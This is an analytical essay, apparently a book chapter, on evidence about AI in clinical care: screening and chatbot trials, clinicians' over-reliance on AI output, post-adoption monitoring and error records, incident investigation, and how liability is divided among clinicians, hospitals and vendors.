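In breast screening, researchers can see the consequences of a missed cancer more easily, because some missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, were the main outcome of the Swedish MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

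The trial randomised 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI tool first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the tool also marked suspicious areas on the mammograms with the highest scores. The researchers could randomise individual women because the software can send each mammogram to one or two readers.

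The numbers of cancers below are calculated from the published rates.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening therefore found a larger share of the cancers without causing more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, defined here as no more than 20% more interval cancers than with the old method. The upper limit of 18% was just within that margin.

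The increase in sensitivity is hard to interpret because detecting a cancer raises sensitivity whether or not the woman benefits. Two groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, but the AI group's total was about 65 higher. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later without AI, so those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused trouble, and finding them exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The reduction in interval cancers is more direct evidence of benefit, but it amounts to about 11 women and could be due to chance.

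The AI also both gave radiologists information about each image and selected which images a second radiologist would read. The trial can't show that one radiologist with AI is as good as two without it, because two radiologists still read the riskiest images. It also can't show how much of the extra detection came from the AI's marks and how much from radiologists knowing its score.

Medical Device Network reports that the researchers intended the score to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm on a low-risk image and less likely to overlook a cancer on a high-risk one. But a low score on an image with cancer could reassure its only reader. In the eye-tracking experiment described earlier, breast screening readers using AI overlooked more of the cancers that the tool had missed. If this had happened often in Sweden and nothing had offset it, interval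 cancers should have increased. They didn't clearly increase, which is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but some women with low scores may still have been worse off while others benefited.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), an earlier analysis of the trial, reported 44% fewer readings with AI. That reduction would be useful where radiologists are scarce, even if women's results were only as good as before.

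### An interview before the appointment

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. At two hospitals in western China, patients spent about three and a half minutes answering its questions by text or voice. The chatbot then wrote a report for the specialist with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomised 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it.

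Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who didn't use it, a reduction of 28.7%, or about 76 seconds. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading before the patient came in, so the net saving was about 65 seconds. They also rated the chatbot's reports as much more helpful than the usual ones, though the usual ones contained only the patient's age and sex.

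Doctors read the reports on the patient's phone, an arrangement the researchers chose to prevent direct copying into the notes. It seems to have worked, since the notes showed no sign of copying, and other hospitals could do the same.

A doctor can still adopt a diagnosis without copying any text. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses as one of the features they valued most. In a sample of cases, the report's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's about two-thirds of the time. Clear disagreement was rare, and most of the remaining notes were blank. The agreement might mean that both were right or that the report influenced the specialist. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because its outcomes did not include whether the diagnoses later proved correct.

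### Certified software that saved time

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (September 2026) reported that certified diagnostic software made doctors faster but no more accurate. The report is based on ALLIANCE, a randomised trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. Its conclusions about "real clinical workflows" go too far because the trial used written cases. The trial belongs with the reader studies, although the software it tested, Prof. Valmed, has been on sale for medical use in the European Union since 2025.

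According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three patients from published case reports. All three had uncommon diseases, such as Cogan syndrome, which affects the eyes and hearing. Only about a quarter of the physicians specialised in rheumatology.

Before getting help, the two groups were right in 22% and 23% of cases. The first group reached 33.3% with Prof. Valmed, and the second reached 35.0% with its usual resources. The physicians with Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case instead of 206. Saving almost two minutes at about the same accuracy could be useful in a clinic if doctors used the time to help the patient.

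Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, exactly as often as the physicians who used it. This is what one would expect if the physicians mostly adopted its answers, though it could be a coincidence. The researchers' exploratory analysis also suggested substantial over-reliance. The physicians were overconfident as well, with an average confidence of 57% in diagnoses that were right a third of the time. The AI doesn't fully explain this, because the group without it was overconfident too.

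A better tool might have produced a different result, since a tool that is right only a third of the time gives its users few correct answers to adopt. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with ChatGPT-4o chose the right diagnosis in 77.5% of written cases, compared with 32.4% for students with ordinary resources. The students and physicians may have faced cases of different difficulty, so the trials don't show which product is better.

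### Rare harms

The trials with patients all compared care that used an AI tool to care that didn't. None had a group in which the tool acted alone, so they can't show how many of its errors the clinicians prevented. They are also likely to miss rare harms, even when they enrol thousands of people.

The Kenyan trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers judged that AI Consult had caused none of them. If the tool caused one such event in every 5,000 patients, a group of 4,693 patients would still include none about 39% of the time. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so at that rate the tool would seriously harm someone about every five days if every clinician used it. Agweyu and colleagues call AI assistance safe in the trial's summary, but the data better support the more cautious statement in their discussion, that finding no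 difference isn't evidence of equal safety.

The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, for whom a wrong decision could be most dangerous. The panel that judged the tool's advice looked at red alerts, but some of the worst mistakes might involve a green tick. If Njeri had seen a green tick for the baby with the heart defect, she might have sent him home reassured. A later reviewer would see an ordinary missed diagnosis and no bad advice. To find such harm, researchers would have to compare the rate of missed diagnoses with and without the tool, which requires far more patients than reviewing individual events.

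Larger trials would help, but they take longer, and the tools change in the meantime. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda can replace the language model with a newer one. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but it may also make different ones. Thousands of safe visits with the old model are therefore only partial evidence about the new one, and clinics need to keep monitoring for rare harms after the trial ends.

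## Monitoring, investigation and responsibility after adoption

A clinic that monitors only its software will overlook changes in the people who use it. Suppose an X-ray tool is wrong on 50 of every 1,000 images all year. In January, the radiologists miss 15 of those 50 errors. By December, after months in which the tool was nearly always right, they miss 30. The tool is as accurate as before, but twice as many of its errors reach patients.

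New staff change the dyad too, because they haven't seen the mistakes that made their colleagues wary of the tool. So does a different mix of patients. In the earlier chest X-ray example, half the tool's marks were right when 10% of patients had cancer, but only one in twelve when 1% did. Radiologists who keep the same habits when they move from the first group to the second will trust far too many marks.

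Both kinds of change happen in practice. *From model failure to system harm* cites a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally, whose false positives increased over time. It also cites a study in which endoscopists responded less and less to an AI's prompts over a series of colonoscopies.

An update can cause trouble even if it improves the tool. Suppose the old version often marked the place where the collarbone crosses a rib, and only one such mark in 40 was a real abnormality. Radiologists learned to dismiss these marks. The new version makes fewer of them, and one in five is real. Each mark a radiologist dismisses out of habit is now eight times as likely to be a real abnormality, and she may not know that the tool has changed. Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* reports that, in one analysis, 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices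 had been updated at least once.

### What to record

To notice such changes, a hospital needs a record of what the clinician and the tool each did.

| Record for each decision | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The output as the clinician saw it, including a blank screen | A language model may give a different answer if someone asks again later |
| The model version and threshold | Errors may begin with an update |
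| The clinician's judgement before seeing the output, where possible | It separates errors the tool caused from errors she would have made anyway |
| The final action | It shows whether she followed the output |
| The time from output to action | Four seconds is too short to check a drug plan |
| The outcome, once known | Without it, nobody can say who was right |

With these records, the hospital can assign each decision to one of the eight reliance patterns. The clinician's first judgement is the hardest to get, but a hospital could collect it on one shift a month by hiding the AI tool's output until the clinician has answered.

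Some hospitals can't record which version of an AI tool they are using. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial AI scribes and could not get a version identifier for any of them. Research studies often omit how clinicians responded to the AI. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found no study that reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

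Following an AI's recommendations through to the final decision can show how many harmful ones remain. *From model failure to system harm* describes a review of 1,469 visits to Kenyan clinics in which an AI made actively harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians may have planned the harmful step before seeing the AI's advice, but only a record of their first judgement could show how many.

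### Two meanings of a 5% override rate

How often clinicians reject the tool's output is the easiest thing to count, but it is also easy to misread. In each of two hypothetical hospitals, clinicians override 50 of 1,000 outputs, and every case has two possible answers.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 36 | 45 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 14 | 5 |
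| Missed-error rate | 10% | 78% |
| Wrong final decisions | 18 | 160 |

A 5% override rate could come from a hospital with a good tool and attentive clinicians, or from one with a poor tool whose clinicians accept most of its errors.

Checking whether the overrides were justified would make the comparison more misleading. At Hospital B, 90% were justified, compared with 72% at Hospital A, probably because Hospital B's clinicians reject only the most obvious mistakes. The difference would show up in a review of the outputs that clinicians accepted. If an expert at each hospital re-examined 100 of these at random, the expert would find about 16 errors at Hospital B and probably none or one at Hospital A. The expert should judge each case before seeing the tool's output, which could mislead her too.

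A slow decline is harder to spot. Suppose a hospital expects one error per 100 accepted outputs and finds two, three, two and three in successive months. No single month looks alarming, but a cumulative-sum chart adds up the excess errors, giving running totals of 1, 3, 4 and 6. If the limit for starting an investigation were 5, the hospital would start one after the fourth month. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, propose such charts for tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI that grades other AI systems. The same method would work for tracking errors that a dyad misses.

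### Finding events and errors in notes

Most hospitals still depend on staff to report problems. MedStar Health lets its staff flag in its safety reporting system that AI may have played a part, but Raj Ratwani called this a "weak solution" at an event covered by Healthcare Innovation. A nurse who notices a wrong dose may blame a colleague or the pharmacy without considering the software that drafted the order. MedStar is therefore working towards testing its AI tools regularly.

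Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a similar flag. It also has an inbox for problems that aren't safety events, and clinicians who know about AI help review the reports. Nicoleta Economou, who runs the programme, said many health systems have no consistent way to link an event to a particular AI system. This gap matters because software can repeat one mistake across many patients before anybody sees a pattern.

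National reports have the same weakness. In one analysis of 266 reports to the FDA about machine-learning devices, 16% described actual harm. But nobody knows how many times clinicians used the devices, so the reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

AI-written notes are a good test of whether hospitals can find errors, because a wrong note may do no harm until another clinician relies on it months later. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three AI scribes and got 565 notes. One set of AI checks looked for possible errors, and two language models then tried to refute each one. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Many of the errors involved allergies and medicines. Two of the scribes also recorded what patients said on the telephone as physical examination findings.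 In one call the clinician said she couldn't examine the patient, but the note still had an examination section describing the rash.

The scribes had no access to a patient record, which a hospital would often supply. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%, but the counting method affects it much more. When the researchers gave the same model a lenient instruction, it confirmed 79.0% of possible errors instead of 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Two vendors' error rates are comparable only if the same people or programs counted both.

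These were unedited drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot with real patients, 31 physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe had helped them write. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the notes they rated. The true share could be higher, since omissions are easy to overlook.

Some errors by AI scribes are absurd enough that clinicians catch them. A Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic describes in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* how its scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). The same scribe once wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient mentioned his cancer history. This error is more plausible, and a tired cardiologist could easily sign the note without noticing it.

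Hospitals can't ask clinicians to reread every note, so some developers use a second language model to grade the notes the first one writes. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that such graders detect added or altered content well. But across eight designs, the graders did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed. A note can therefore get a good grade even if it omits an instruction to seek emergency care when chest pain returns. Clinicians still need to check a random sample of notes against the recording or transcript, because they can't tell from the note alone what is missing.

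### Reconstructing an incident

Once a hospital knows a patient has come to harm, it has to work out how. According to Johnston and colleagues, Macrae argues that investigators can't explain the harm by examining the AI alone. Investigators also need evidence about the patient's care, the experience of the people involved, local management and the regulation of the tool.

The London Protocol, a widely used method for analysing healthcare incidents, offers a way to organise that evidence. *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents* (Vincent, Adams and colleagues, 2024) revises the protocol and treats each incident as a "window on the system". Reviewers establish the chronology, identify what went well and which problems arose in the patient's care, and ask why the safeguards failed. They then look for contributory factors at eight levels. The revision made information systems and technology,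 including AI, a separate level. Vincent and colleagues avoid the term "root cause" because an incident usually has many causes, and they keep the review separate from any disciplinary process.

Johnston and colleagues propose using this protocol to reconstruct how the tool, the clinicians and the setting worked together as care unfolded, and only then deciding who was responsible. Their proposal is a short letter with no worked case, so the example that follows is invented.

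A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department at night with chest pain. His heart tests are normal. An AI tool reports "no findings" on his chest X-ray, and a junior doctor sends him home. Six months later, a CT scan shows lung cancer where the X-ray had shown a faint shadow.

A conventional review might conclude that the doctor missed the shadow and needs training. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* found that investigations still focus on individual actions, and that a third of their recommendations were to review a policy or educate staff.

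The log for this case shows that the doctor looked at the image before the tool's output appeared and typed "possible shadow, right upper lung". She then saw the output, "no findings", and 40 seconds later recorded the X-ray as clear. The tool had given the image a score of 0.56, below its threshold of 0.60. An update nine days earlier had raised the threshold from 0.50 to reduce false alarms.

The doctor did well to spot the shadow. The first problem in the man's care was that the doctor dropped this correct suspicion after seeing the tool's output (pattern 100). The safeguard was a radiologist's recheck of every overnight X-ray the next morning, but the tool had put images without marks at the bottom of his list. He reached this one six days later, saw no box and agreed that it was clear. The hospital had counted on two separate checks, but the same missing box may have reassured both the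 doctor and the radiologist.

| Level | What the reviewers find |
|---|---|
| Patient | His chest pain directed attention to his heart |
| Individual staff | The doctor had learned that the old version marked almost everything |
| Task | No rule covered a shadow that the tool didn't mark |
| Team | The doctor had no senior colleague to ask that night |
| Work environment | Fourteen patients were waiting |
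| Information systems and technology | The threshold had changed, and the screen gave no score |
| Organisation | Only the radiology department received notice of the update |
| Institutional context | A national target put pressure on waiting times |

The reviewers can test this account. They run the stored image through the old version, which draws a box. They also show the image to 20 other doctors, ten with the "no findings" message and ten without it. If seven doctors without the message ask for a scan and only three with it do, the message probably mattered, though a test this small can't prove it.

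Vincent and colleagues caution against making recommendations from a single incident. The reviewers therefore search for every X-ray since the update that scored between 0.50 and 0.60. They find 140 and ask a radiologist to reread them without the tool. They then call back two more patients, who would not have benefited from retraining one doctor.

Johnston and colleagues argue that investigators need only enough evidence to explain what happened, as they do with a clinician's thinking, so they don't have to understand the model's internal calculations. They do need records of the score, the threshold and what the screen showed, some of which the manufacturer may hold. The letter therefore suggests new duties to log, keep and share these records.

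### Blame for agreeing and for disagreeing

The junior doctor could now face a lawsuit for accepting a wrong output, though she might have been in more trouble for rejecting a correct one.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November Axios story, reported on experiments with mock jurors. In the first, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed an abnormality, and the researchers varied what an AI tool had found. In a follow-up with 282 people, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the AI always found the abnormality, and the researchers varied how often the radiologist looked at the images. The table gives the results for a missed brain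 bleed.

| What the mock jurors read | Found against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| Follow-up: the AI found it, and the radiologist looked once, afterwards | nearly 75% |
| Follow-up: the AI found it, and the radiologist looked before and after | 53% |

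When the AI had found a lung cancer that the radiologist missed, 78.7% of the mock jurors sided with the patient. The jurors read short summaries and did not deliberate as a real jury would, so the exact percentages mean little, but the differences are large. The differences also depend on a selection that happens in real courts, where patients sue only over the AI marks that a radiologist wrongly dismissed. A jury may therefore never hear of the many false alarms he rightly dismissed unless someone presents the tool's error rate. When jurors saw error rates, fewer ruled against the radiologist.

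Such verdicts would encourage radiologists to agree with the AI or to order an extra scan whenever it marks something. Reading the image before seeing the AI's output seems to protect radiologists, and it also gives the hospital their initial judgement, which it needs for monitoring. But this requires a second reading, and Bettelheim notes that doctors may not have time for one.

People seem to judge doctors more leniently when they follow an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. The AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, US adults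 rated accepting it at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it at 4.74. German physicians, who often advise courts as experts, showed a similar gap.

When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, US adults rated accepting and rejecting it about the same, at 5.16 and 5.03, so following unusual advice neither protected the doctor nor counted against her. The 248 physicians were too few to settle this comparison, since their results were compatible with rating acceptance up to 0.75 points higher than rejection.

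Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers say doctors carry an almost "superhuman" burden. According to a summary of their *JAMA Health Forum* article in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, doctors must avoid both relying on wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, often without knowing how the tool reached its answer. Yet research shows that people hold the physician more liable than the hospital, the vendor or the regulator. The article recommends that hospitals provide checklists and simulation training, track outcomes, and tell doctors where the AI has helped and where it hasn't. Giving doctors this feedback seems the most useful step, because a radiologist who learns that one in five collarbone marks is now real can change her usual response to them, whereas a checklist adds another task.

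### Who should be responsible

There is a good case for keeping responsibility with the clinician. She can examine the patient, ask about his wishes and reject the tool's advice, and the patient has one identifiable person to hold to account. If the law shielded her completely, she would have less reason to check the advice, and the hospital and the manufacturer could each blame the other. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) keeps the clinician as the legally accountable decision-maker but would also require institutions to validate the tools, and would not accept good average results as sufficient, because averages can conceal harm to minority groups.

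The case for sharing responsibility is that the clinician controls only part of what goes wrong. The junior doctor didn't choose the threshold, write "no findings" on the screen or decide who heard about the update. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who absorb the blame for other people's decisions. In their simulated consultations, clinicians and the actors playing patients all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. Manufacturers also have less reason to fix a fault if someone else pays for it. Ratwani points out that contracts typically protect vendors of electronic records from liability, and he sees the same thing happening with AI.

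The American Medical Association has published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and it opposes contract clauses that shift vendors' liability to others (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It also wants laws that shield clinicians when AI products harm patients, and that make AI companies carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations. In the UK, the Medical Protection Society has also warned about liability sinks, Patient Safety Learning reports. Both organisations represent doctors and so have an interest in limiting doctors' liability, and the society's foundation funded the research by Lawton and colleagues, but the argument about control doesn't depend on that interest.

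*From model failure to system harm* suggests dividing responsibility roughly according to who controls what. Developers are responsible for the model's data, versions and known limits, and hospitals for local testing, workflow, monitoring and incident response. Clinicians need usable information about uncertainty, the authority to override the tool and enough time to check its output. In the invented case, the manufacturer would have to justify the new threshold, and the hospital would have to explain why the emergency department never heard about it. The doctor would still have to explain why she dropped her suspicion without asking anyone, but a fair judgement would take account of the fourteen patients waiting.

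This division is hard to apply without the log, but the log can also be used against clinicians in court. The entry "possible shadow, right upper lung" helped the reviewers most, and it would also be the most damaging evidence against the doctor. If clinicians expect lawyers to use their first impressions against them, they will type vaguer ones or none. A hospital can keep its safety review separate from discipline, but it can't promise that a court will never see the records. Deleting them is also risky. Berz points out that courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve or disclose information it controls.
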